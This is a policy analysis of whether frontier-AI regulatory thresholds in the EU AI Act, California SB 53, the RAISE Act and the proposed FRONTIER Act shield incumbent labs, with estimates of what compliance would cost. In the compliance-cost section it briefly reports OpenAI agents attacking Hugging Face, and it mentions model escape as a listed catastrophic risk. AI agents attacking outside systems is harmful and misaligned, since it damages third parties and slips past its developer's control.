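The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union began to enforce in May 2018, imposed duties on companies without requiring them to get a license or approval. App developers, for example, had to ask users' permission before using their data to target advertisements, and had to let users see, correct and erase that data. The GDPR is therefore a better guide to the effect of ordinary compliance duties than airline or drug regulation is.

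*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It concluded that GDPR caused about a third of available apps to exit, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. It also modeled the market with and without the law, and estimated that GDPR reduces both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run. NBER's summary of the study, *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, adds that European apps became less intrusive. The study didn't put a value on that privacy.

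A response from the University of Oxford (2022) disputes how much of this the law caused. The study had no control group of comparable apps unaffected by the law, and the Oxford critics say it also left out a key variable. They think it probably overestimates the exits, and that other changes in the Play Store may explain them better. The lack of a control group is a serious weakness, because a before-and-after comparison attributes to the GDPR everything else that happened to Android apps in the spring of 2018. The data also stop in 2019, so the estimate of a permanent loss comes from the model.

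For their 2023 paper on privacy and market concentration, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside vendors more than 27,000 popular websites around the world used for services such as advertising and measuring traffic. In the week after enforcement of the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, began, websites' use of vendors for EU residents fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, mostly because Google and Facebook gained share.

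Most of this didn't last. By the end of 2018, the number of vendors and market concentration had returned to roughly where they would have been otherwise. The effect persisted only in advertising, the category regulators had examined most closely. Websites may have expected strict enforcement and relaxed when it didn't come. If so, the rebound isn't very reassuring, because firm enforcement might have kept the small vendors out.

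The small vendors also lost business for a reason other than fixed costs. A website could be held responsible for what its vendors did with personal data, so it had a reason to keep the vendors it trusted. Something similar could happen in AI if a hospital or a bank became responsible for the model it used. Its lawyers might prefer a well-known lab to a startup, even if the startup had complied with every rule.

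The app result is much harder to apply to AI rules that cover only frontier developers. One person can write an app in a few weeks, and the GDPR gave small developers no general exemption. A fixed cost that a frontier developer would hardly notice could easily exceed what such an app earns. AI rules would resemble the GDPR far more if they covered every small company building on an AI model.

### French companies that stop at 49 employees

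French data show how companies respond to an exemption threshold. Many French labor laws apply only to companies with at least 50 employees, which must, for instance, set up a works council and a health and safety committee and share profits with their staff. In a 2016 paper, Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied all French firms between 1995 and 2007. They found a bulge of companies just below the threshold and a sharp drop at 50, whereas the number of firms declined smoothly with size elsewhere.

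They estimated from the size of the bulge that the rules raised a company's labor costs by as much as 2.3%. They put the loss to the whole economy at 3.4% of GDP, but that figure depends heavily on the assumption that wages can't fall freely. If they could, the loss would be 1.3%. In their account, small firms are better off overall because larger ones hire less, which holds down the wages all firms pay.

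In a 2023 paper, Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and Van Reenen studied how the same threshold affected innovation, measured mainly by patents. The share of companies that innovated fell sharply just below 50 employees. When demand for their products rose, companies near the line also increased their patenting by less than others did, presumably because growth would have taken them over it. Aghion and his colleagues estimated that the rules reduce innovation in France as a whole by a little over 5%. The loss was in incremental improvements. Companies near the line that did innovate tended to attempt something radical enough to justify crossing it.

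The French laws protect the largest firms from companies that might otherwise have grown to compete with them, such as one that stays at 49 employees instead of reaching 500. They don't stop tiny firms from undercutting the largest ones, because they burden large companies and spare small ones. This differs from the protection that critics of AI rules have in mind.

An AI developer could respond to a compute threshold in the same way. Training with 5% less compute to stay under the threshold would barely reduce a model's quality, so models could well cluster just below it. But a French manufacturer can remain competitive with 49 employees for decades, while an AI developer can't reach the frontier if it holds its training compute constant as the leaders multiply theirs. The threshold would therefore mostly influence companies that weren't trying to reach the frontier. The French estimates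 also come from thousands of firms near the employee threshold, whereas only a handful of AI developers are likely to be near a high compute threshold at any time.

### American startups in general

Americans start fewer new companies, relative to the number that exist, than they did around 1980. If regulation commonly kept entrants out, one might expect it to explain this decline. Nathan Goldschlag and Alexander Tabarrok tested this in a 2018 paper. Tabarrok often criticizes the FDA, so he had no obvious reason to favor a result that cleared regulation of blame. They used an index that counts restrictive words such as "shall" and "must" in federal regulations and estimates which industries each passage applies to. If regulation had caused the decline, the rate of new business formation should have fallen most in the industries where regulation was heaviest or had grown fastest. They found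 no such pattern, and business formation had declined in both lightly and heavily regulated industries.

This is good evidence against the general claim that more regulation means fewer startups. It is weaker evidence about any particular rule, because counting words doesn't show whether a rule requires companies to file a form or lets a regulator refuse them entry. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board turned away 79 airlines under a standard only a few words long. The index also leaves out state and local rules, which matter for AI because American states have been passing their own AI laws.

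Goldschlag and Tabarrok's study is also on the wrong scale for frontier AI. It looked at broad industries with thousands of companies in each, where the loss of two entrants would be undetectable. In a market with eight or ten serious developers, losing two could noticeably change prices.

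## Which AI developers do the thresholds cover?

Europe's data protection law applied to hobbyist app developers as well as to Google. Legislators working on frontier AI have mostly tried to avoid covering such small developers by setting thresholds. The threshold is usually 10^26 operations of training compute in the United States and 10^25 in the European Union. Several laws add a second threshold, based on a developer's revenue or spending, above which heavier duties apply.

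The compute thresholds are for the total number of operations used to train a model. An interviewer in a16z's *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha* gave California's proposed threshold as 10^26 operations per second, which is a speed, not a total. Reaching that speed would take 100 billion chips that each perform a quadrillion operations a second.

| Law or bill | Models covered | Company test for heavier duties | Status in December 2026 |
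|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models above 10^25, plus others the European Commission adds | None | In force; duties for these models began in August 2025 |
| US executive order of 2023 | Above 10^26, or above 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequences | None | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | Above 10^26, if training cost more than $100 million | None | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
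| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million | Enacted; takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Above 10^26 | A revenue line | Enacted in 2026 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Above 10^26 | Two tiers, each with a revenue and a spending line | Introduced in July 2026; under revision |

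The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models. The developer must notify the Commission, but it can argue that its model doesn't pose this risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance because a great many businesses use it.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because of its threshold. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialized ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold but lighter duties.

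Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the three state laws share the 10^26 threshold and use revenue only to decide which developers count as large. Illinois's bill was still awaiting the governor's signature at the time, but American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists it as enacted.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with five cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). As of mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On November 19, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and cosponsor, released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service). The revision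 may change the bill's tiers.

### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer as any entity in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. This basic tier has no revenue test. Developers in this tier must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. The report must cover matters such as the model's intended uses and any assessment of catastrophic risk. Developers must also tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours about any critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's parameters.

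Catastrophic risk has a narrow definition. The model would have to contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident would also have to be a listed type, such as a model escaping its developer's control or giving help with a biological weapon beyond what is publicly available.

A developer counts as a large frontier developer if, over the preceding 36 months, it and its affiliates together had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Such a company must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, pay an outside auditor each year to check that it did, register with the Commerce Department, and report regularly on the risks of using its models internally.

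The thresholds for a very large frontier developer are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, again over 36 months. A developer in this category must also hire a government-licensed verification organization that reports at least every six months. This organization judges whether the company's precautions are good enough, whereas the annual auditor only checks whether the company followed its own plan.

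To fall into a tier, a company must meet both its revenue and spending tests. Many software companies earn $50 million over three years, or about $17 million a year. Spending $1 billion on AI development over the same period means spending more than $330 million a year, so for most companies the spending test will determine whether they count as large.

The bill came out of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison, the June draft of that proposal exempted every developer with revenue of $50 million or less, however large its models, and required licensed verification of all large developers. The July bill extended the basic duties to labs without revenue and required licensed verification only for the richest companies.

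### Four invented companies

The figures below are for the past 36 months, and the European column assumes that each company offers its model there.

| | Startup | Funded lab without revenue | Mid-sized lab | Conglomerate's subsidiary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 5 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| Revenue | $20 million | None | $900 million | $30 million; group, $600 billion |
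| AI spending | $60 million | $4 billion | $2.5 billion | $700 million; group, $40 billion |
| EU AI Act | Ordinary duties | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties |
| California SB 53 | Not covered | Basic duties | Basic duties | Large |
| FRONTIER Act | Not covered | Basic duties | Large | Very large |

The startup has no duties under the American laws, but it does under the EU AI Act. Developers of general-purpose models below the Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations must still keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data, among other duties. The Commission's guidelines treat 10^23 operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Someone worried about small developers has more reason to object to these duties than to the systemic-risk threshold.

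Suppose the startup downloads an open-weight model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, and fine-tunes it on hospital records with very little extra computing. The FRONTIER Act's test for a frontier model counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning. The startup could argue that it isn't a frontier developer, since it never used that much computing itself, and this is probably the better reading. But a cautious investor may want a lawyer's opinion, and an extra sentence in the bill would remove the doubt. SB 1047 had such a rule, which counted fine-tuning only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute.

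Leaving the lab without revenue in the basic tier is harder to justify. The lab has spent $4 billion and trained the largest model of the four, but it doesn't have to publish a safety plan or hire an auditor. If it uses its model only internally, it has no release to report on, though it must still report critical incidents. Replacing "both" with "either" in the definition would make it a large developer and leave the startup exempt.

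The mid-sized lab earned $400 million in the past year, which is below California's $500 million threshold but well above the federal one. The FRONTIER Act would replace the state laws on these subjects with one national standard, which would give this company more duties than California imposes.

The subsidiary would be in the basic tier on its own figures, but its group's revenue and spending make it very large. Counting affiliates stops a rich company from putting its lab in a separate firm and calling it a startup. However, the bill defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. That is surely a mistake, but a rich company's lawyers would notice it.

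### How many developers pass each line?

Labs rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate it. For language models, they commonly multiply the number of parameters used for each token (a fragment of text) by the number of training tokens, and then by six. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that its V3 model of December 2024 used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, well below both thresholds, although the model competed with the best American ones of the time.

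By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models from 12 developers that it believed were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of compute. In March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was the only model above that threshold. Most of the 12 developers were large or very well funded, but they included Mistral, whose revenue is a small fraction of the leaders'. The EU threshold therefore already covers one company that is not an incumbent in the global market.

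Far fewer models had passed 10^26. Epoch estimated that the first was probably xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order that had used that threshold. Epoch projected about ten such models by 2026. These counts are now old, and they may also have been overestimates, since Anthropic has said that public estimates of its models' compute were usually too high.

Companies in the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers are easier to count, because revenue figures are more public. OpenAI and Anthropic easily exceed the $5 billion revenue threshold. No other company that mainly develops models earned even $1 billion a year at last count, so the rest could reach the threshold only with a richer affiliate. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon would far exceed it, and would presumably meet the spending threshold too. The very large tier would therefore have about six members if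 all six companies had trained a model above 10^26, and a few more if other conglomerates had. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, described the bill as focusing on a "handful of companies", which seems fair.

The large tier would probably add only a few more developers. At its 2025 rate, MiniMax, for example, would spend $423 million on research computing over three years. Salaries and other costs would have to add at least $577 million for it to reach $1 billion.

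These numbers count against the simplest version of the claim that thresholds shield incumbents. A rule that applies to six or eight of the richest companies in the world, and not to their smaller rivals, raises costs only for the leaders. A threshold could protect them only if more companies cross it later, or if companies stop growing to stay below it.

### Will a fixed line come to cover small firms?

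When the 2023 order came out, Andrew Ng argued that amounts of computing power that seem enormous today soon become ordinary, so small companies without compliance departments would run into the threshold. David Sacks, a venture investor who has advised the Trump White House on AI, made a similar complaint in October 2026 about a draft bill from Anthropic that sets the threshold at 10^25. He wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

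As computing gets cheaper, smaller developers could afford training runs that cross a fixed threshold. A chip that performs a quadrillion operations a second would take about 28 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. At a rental price of $2 an hour, with the chip always running at full speed, that would cost $56 million. If the price of computing then halves every two years, the same run would cost $14 million after four years and less than $2 million after ten. A run of 10^25 operations would cost a tenth as much, or $5.6 million at the start, which a well-funded startup could already afford. Real chips spend much of their time below full speed, so actual costs would be perhaps two or three times higher, and prices would take a few more years to fall to these levels.

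Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they reduce the compute that a given capability needs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated the reduction at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after. A startup that only wanted to match today's best abilities would never need to cross the American threshold, and by waiting two years it could stay below the European one as well.

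Most companies want to keep up, though. Suppose a follower stays L years behind the leader, and that it can use the same algorithmic improvements as everyone else. The compute it needs is

C(follower) = C(leader, L years ago) / 6^L

A company that matches a leading model one year later reaches the threshold of 10^26 operations only if that model used at least 6 × 10^26. For a company two years behind, the figure is 3.6 × 10^27. Followers therefore cross the threshold only if the leaders have gone well beyond it.

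If the leaders' training compute grows fourfold a year, a follower one year behind crosses a given threshold about 2.3 years after they do, and a follower two years behind crosses it after about 4.6 years. By then, a run of 10^26 operations would cost around $11 million in the example above. Ng would be right, and the law would cover companies that were neither rich nor near the frontier. But if the leaders stop increasing the compute they use for each model, the followers never cross the threshold.

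In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning projected that the growth would continue, with between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 and between 45 and 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. The number of companies could be much smaller, since a single lab may release several models a year. Still, a rule meant for a few exceptional models would by then apply to dozens.

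### Incumbents below the line

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. He also wrote that better algorithms had contributed more to recent gains in capability than extra computing had.

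This is a problem for every American law in the table, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models would not count as frontier models, even though it had the highest reported revenue of any company that mainly develops models. This assumes that Anthropic adds up compute the same way the statutes do. The FRONTIER Act's revenue and spending tests don't solve the problem, since they apply only to companies that already count as frontier developers. A lab that earned $65 billion a year but kept every training run at 9 × 10^25 operations would have no duties under the bill.

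The bill covers a company that has even one model above the threshold, and "most" allows for one. But it requires release reports only for models above the threshold, and the company's safety plan need cover only those models. A lab could therefore comply fully without reporting on its most capable model, if that model was also its most efficient and so fell below the threshold. Labs often publish safety reports voluntarily, but the law adds little if it relies on them to do so.

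This evidence makes Ng's prediction less likely, at least for the 10^26 line, because if a lab stays below the line, its followers will too. But it also means that the law may be weaker than it looks, which is closer to corrosive capture than to the classic kind, although the weakness could have arisen without lobbying. The line dates from 2023, when compute was a better guide to which models were the most capable.

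*Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal analysis of these thresholds, warned that a compute threshold may stop identifying the systems regulators care about as training becomes more efficient. LawAI, a legal research institute, told California's working group on frontier models that numerical thresholds are especially likely to become obsolete and will need updating. It didn't consider this a reason to abandon them, since governments set cutoffs on continuous quantities in every other field.

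### A line that can only go up

Under the FRONTIER Act, a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. The official would have to consider raising them at least every two years.

The bill requires the official to consider progress in both hardware and algorithms. Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise the threshold, because more small companies can reach it, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because a model with the same capability, and so perhaps the same danger, needs less compute. If algorithmic efficiency rose sixfold each year, the threshold would have to fall to about 2.8 × 10^24 by the first two-year review to cover the same capabilities as at the start. Even if the official recognized this, Congress would have to pass another law to lower the threshold.

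The restriction helps protect against classic capture. An official who can lower the threshold can extend the rules to a troublesome young competitor, and the leading labs would be well placed to suggest it. But the bill does not prevent corrosive capture, because the labs could also lobby to raise the threshold. If the compute threshold rose to 10^27, any company whose models all fell below it would lose its duties, however large the company was.

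The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold. Changing the threshold in California's SB 53 requires legislation, though the state's technology department must recommend updates each year from 2027. SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the compute threshold from 2027 but kept the $100 million cost test, so a fall in computing prices alone could not have extended the law to models below that cost.

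Another option is a threshold that moves automatically. Kumar and Manning considered covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far. On their median forecast, this would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. It would solve Ng's problem but not Kaplan's, because a frontier model could still use less than a tenth of that compute. Regulators would also have to know how large the largest run was.

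### Models or companies?

a16z would prefer to measure companies. In a16z's *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds*, the firm recommends revenue as the test for exempting small developers. a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup* adds that lines based on compute or training cost don't suit the way startups work. A young company may spend most of what it has raised on one training run, and its compute then makes it look like a giant.

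Revenue is clearly the better measure if the aim is to spare companies that can't afford compliance. Accountants already check it, and better algorithms don't make it obsolete. But it is a poor measure of danger. Any rule based on revenue alone would exempt the hypothetical lab with $4 billion and no customers, and an investor whose companies often raise large sums long before they sell much has an obvious reason to favor that exemption.

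Compute is at least a property of the model, but it is a poor measure of what the developer can afford, and each year it becomes a worse measure of what the model can do. A list of dangerous capabilities, which Altman preferred, would fit the purpose best, but someone has to test a model to find out whether the law covers it, and testing adds a cost for small developers.

A threshold based on spending on AI development avoids several of these problems. It covers a well-funded lab with no revenue and a lab whose models are unusually efficient, and a startup can't cross a $1 billion threshold by accident. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating companies on roughly this basis instead of regulating individual models. But a small team might one day build something dangerous for much less, and a spending threshold wouldn't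 cover it.

The FRONTIER Act already defines AI spending and sets a figure for it, but the figure applies only to companies that have crossed the compute threshold and have revenue. A bill could instead cover any developer that trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and, separately, any company that spent $1 billion on AI development in three years. That bill would keep the startup exempt, place fuller duties on the lab without revenue, and still apply to Anthropic if the company never trained another model above the threshold.

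## What would compliance cost an entrant?

Suppose a young company has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Over three years it has earned a little more than $50 million and spent $1 billion on AI development. Under the FRONTIER Act it would count as a large frontier developer and would have to write a safety plan and hire an auditor. Its lawyers could quickly list the new duties but would struggle to find a reliable figure for the cost.

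### What a covered developer has to do

California's SB 53 is the best guide to the basic duties because it is already in force. A developer with revenue above $500 million must write, publish and follow a safety framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risks, what it does about them, and how it protects the weights (the parameters) of unreleased models from theft. It must also summarize its risk assessments whenever it releases a frontier model and report to the state on the risks of internal use, normally every three months. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in danger. The law doesn't specify the tests or what counts as passing them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, called the approach "very light-touch".

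Frontier developers with less revenue have the same deadlines for reporting incidents, but their release reports need only seven items, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. An employee could probably write a release report in an afternoon.

Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits from SB 53, but the FRONTIER Act includes one. The bill would also give its new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

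The leading labs already do much of this. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all adopted frameworks that require stronger security for more dangerous capabilities. Labs also publish system cards, which describe a new model and its test results, and SB 53 accepts these in place of a separate report. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading labs' industry body, describes outside assessors checking a developer's risk assessments. Compulsory yearly audits would be new, and legal deadlines for reporting incidents to a government were also new when introduced.

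A law therefore raises costs less for an incumbent than for an entrant that has done none of this work. The entrant can copy the structure of a published framework for free, but it still has to hire people who can test, for example, whether a model can help with biological weapons.

### The published estimates

No independent body appears to have measured what a frontier developer has spent to comply with any of these laws. Most published figures are forecasts, often from people who wanted stricter or lighter rules.

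The most detailed cost estimate for general-purpose models is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The Future Society, a nonprofit, was arguing for stricter duties at the time. The analysis estimated the cost of complying with a demanding draft of the EU's rules. It assumed five extra staff at San Francisco salaries for at least three months, an external evaluation that the model fails the first time, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The total was about €0.8 million for a model trained with 10^24 operations and €1.4 million for one trained with 10^26. The Future Society estimated these costs at 1.34% and 0.07% of the investment in each model, respectively.

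The percentages are less convincing than the totals because the investment includes the full purchase price of the chips, which brings the total for a model trained with 10^26 operations to €2 billion. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of training such a model at around $100 million. The same compliance bill is about 1.5% of that, some twenty times the published share. The true figure lies between the two, since a developer also pays for salaries and failed experiments but can use its chips for more than one model.

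Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a critic of such laws, used a more unusual method. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), he asked several chatbots to read the RAISE Act as then drafted and estimate how many hours of work compliance would take. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. At $101 an hour, a wage that California's economists have used for lawyers, the highest first-year estimate would cost about $280,000. At $395 an hour, which Rinehart gives elsewhere as the market rate for some contract engineers, it would cost $1.1 million.

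A campaigner for stricter rules and a critic of them both estimated compliance costs at roughly $1 million or less. That is mildly reassuring, although they were assessing different laws and neither had a company's accounts to check against.

The US Commerce Department also estimated the work needed to comply with a reporting rule it proposed under the 2023 executive order. According to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), the department expected 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each if there were 15. Industry groups called this far too low. The chief executive of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company. Official estimates of paperwork have a poor record in both directions. When federal auditors reviewed 200 of them in 2018, they found one that was too low by up to $270 million and another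 that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives rough estimates of audit costs, "with very high uncertainty". An audit at the level of today's best practice might cost $300,000 to $600,000, one with deeper access to the company $1 million or more, and continuous verification several million dollars a year. Many of the contributors work for organizations that audit or evaluate AI, so they have an interest in audits, but it's hard to say whether that would push the estimates up or down. The US Chamber of Commerce, which has no such interest, put the cost of audits at "hundreds of thousands of dollars" in comments cited in NTIA's *Required Evaluations*.

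The evaluation group METR used about $400,000 of access to OpenAI's models in six days while investigating the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). It used most of that access to read the agents' messages. OpenAI supplied the access free, but a smaller lab whose own model was less capable might have had to buy it.

There seems to be no published estimate of what it costs to follow the EU's Code of Practice, the voluntary guide to the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. CSET says signing the Code should be cheaper than proving compliance another way, because regulators presume that a company following it is obeying the Act. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models only in August 2026. The debate over SB 1047 also provides little evidence about cost. Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley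 is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) reported that opponents said testing would cripple startups, while supporters said the bill wouldn't cover them. The two sides were arguing more about which companies the bill would cover than about how much compliance would cost.

### Two popular numbers

The Fortune opinion piece *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) includes two larger figures.

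The first is that compliance adds about 17% to the cost of AI systems. The piece credits "industry estimates", but the number matches one in a 2021 study that the European Commission ordered from CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and two partners for its assessment of the AI Act. The study concerned "high-risk" applications, such as software that grades students. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, from the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, applied the 17% to all AI spending. CEPS objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that only about a tenth of AI systems would be high-risk, and that a company would pay the full 17% only if it was doing none of the required work already.

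CEPS was defending its own work, and its critics had some good points. Axel Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, complained that the official calculation assumed a wage of €32 an hour, which is very low for AI specialists. Commission staff also left out the cost of a quality management system because most companies already had one, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021). New companies often don't have one, and CEPS estimated that it would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. Outside assessment adds less. BSI, a certification company, charges €2,390 a day according to its price list, *AI fees conformity assessment activities* (2025), so a ten-day assessment would cost about €24,000.

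Neither the 17% nor the quality system is much help in estimating compliance costs for frontier labs. The percentage came from roughly €29,000 of compliance work on a product that cost €170,000 to develop. At that rate, a lab that spends $333 million a year would pay $57 million, about fifty times the highest staff cost in Rinehart's exercise.

The second number is $344,000, which the Fortune piece presents as the cost per project of navigating American AI rules for PerceptIn, a self-driving startup that later closed. The figure comes from *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (2023) by Wu and Liu, who were PerceptIn's chief operating officer and chief executive. But their examples are from China, a European city and Japan, and include $500,000 spent on promotion and preparation to win the confidence of Japanese officials. A further claim, that compliance can turn a 13% profit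 margin into a 7% loss, is about a hypothetical company with $2 million in revenue whose fixed compliance cost triples from $200,000 to $600,000.

PerceptIn had budgeted 20 days of staff time for the European project but needed 400, because each answer led to more questions from the regulator. A small company can't easily absorb an underestimate that large.

### Compared with what a developer spends

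A company at the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold spends about $333 million a year on AI development, and one at the $10 billion threshold spends about $3.3 billion a year. The first row below assumes that compliance costs $5 million a year.

The second row is deliberately too high. It adds $5 million for continuous verification, $1.1 million for staff, the cryptocurrency executive's $815,500, about $500,000 for a quality system, and another $400,000 for an investigation like METR's. Some of these overlap. The third row doubles the total in case the underlying estimates are too low.

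| Annual compliance bill | Share of $333 million | Share of $3.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| $8 million | 2.4% | 0.24% |
| $16 million | 4.8% | 0.48% |

The critics are right that the same compliance cost would take up ten times as large a share of the smaller company's budget. But it's hard to believe that 2.4% would decide whether a company tries to build a frontier model, when chip prices can easily change its budget by more than that. The smaller company would also pay less, because only the larger one would need continuous verification by a licensed organization. With a $1 million audit and $1.5 million of other work, the smaller company would spend 0.75% of its budget on compliance.

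Compliance would take a larger share of an entrant's budget at the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 operations. If training with 10^26 operations costs $100 million, training with 10^25 costs about $10 million. For a run that size, The Future Society's method gives a compliance bill of nearly €1 million, about a tenth of the training cost. If salaries and experiments bring the whole project to $40 million, the share falls to a little under 3%, which a startup would notice but could probably survive.

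For companies trying to build frontier models, compliance should become a smaller share of the total cost. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027, and even the $8 million compliance bill would be less than 1% of that.

### What the sums leave out

None of these estimates includes the cost of serious protection for model weights. SB 53 lets a developer describe whatever security it has. The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements for frameworks could demand more, but the bill doesn't specify how much. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company then met the third of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organization. The third level is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and the fifth to stop foreign governments. If the Act's minimum were near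 the top of that scale, security could cost far more than all the paperwork and audits combined, and most of that cost would be fixed.

Monitoring could also be expensive, but its cost grows with the size of the company. TNW reports that OpenAI uses 20% of its computing to monitor its own systems. If a regulator treated that as best practice, an entrant with $200 million of computing would have to devote $40 million of that to monitoring. OpenAI would devote the same proportion, so the rule would make frontier AI more expensive without favoring the largest lab.

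Penalties, by contrast, can take a larger share of a smaller company's budget. The FRONTIER Act allows fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, whatever the company's size. At the maximum rate, filing a report 30 days late would cost $30 million, which is 9% of a year's spending at the $1 billion line and 0.9% at the $10 billion line. A court might well fine a small company less, but its investors can't count on that. According to Rinehart, an early draft of the RAISE Act set fines at 5% to 15% of a developer's compute costs, which would have kept them in proportion. SB 53 instead has a fixed maximum of $1 million, which weighs more heavily on a smaller company.

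Management time may be the hardest cost to see. Wu and Liu point out that when engineers stop building a product to answer a regulator's questions, their salaries still appear in the accounts as research and development. A study based on company accounts would therefore miss some of the burden.

The cost of liability is even harder to estimate. SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk but excuses those made reasonably and in good faith. A cautious startup might still pay a lawyer to review its entire safety report.

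### Startups below the thresholds

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has cited SB 53 and the RAISE Act as laws that shield smaller labs with a $500 million revenue threshold. *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) responds that startups dispute this, and that lawmakers should look at companies' actual experience. Labs below the threshold still have the basic duties if they train a large enough model, but those duties cost little, and very few startups will ever train a model that large.

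Most startups build on models that other companies have trained, so they complain about how the rules would affect those models. *Startup News Digest 08/15/25* (2025), from the startup lobbying group Engine, warned that the RAISE Act would discourage developers from offering models, especially open ones, by making them liable for what users did. The AI Alliance, which promotes open-source AI, said the bill would probably act as a "de facto ban" on releasing large open-source models in New York. Encode, which campaigned for the bill, replied that small startups were completely exempt and would benefit from being able to trust the models they used.

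Belfield also replies that compliance would be "a small fraction of the overall cost of development". He gives no calculation, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, funded his work. The figures above support his claim for models near the American threshold. But his claim is about labs that the law covers, and it doesn't address a startup's worry about losing its supplier.

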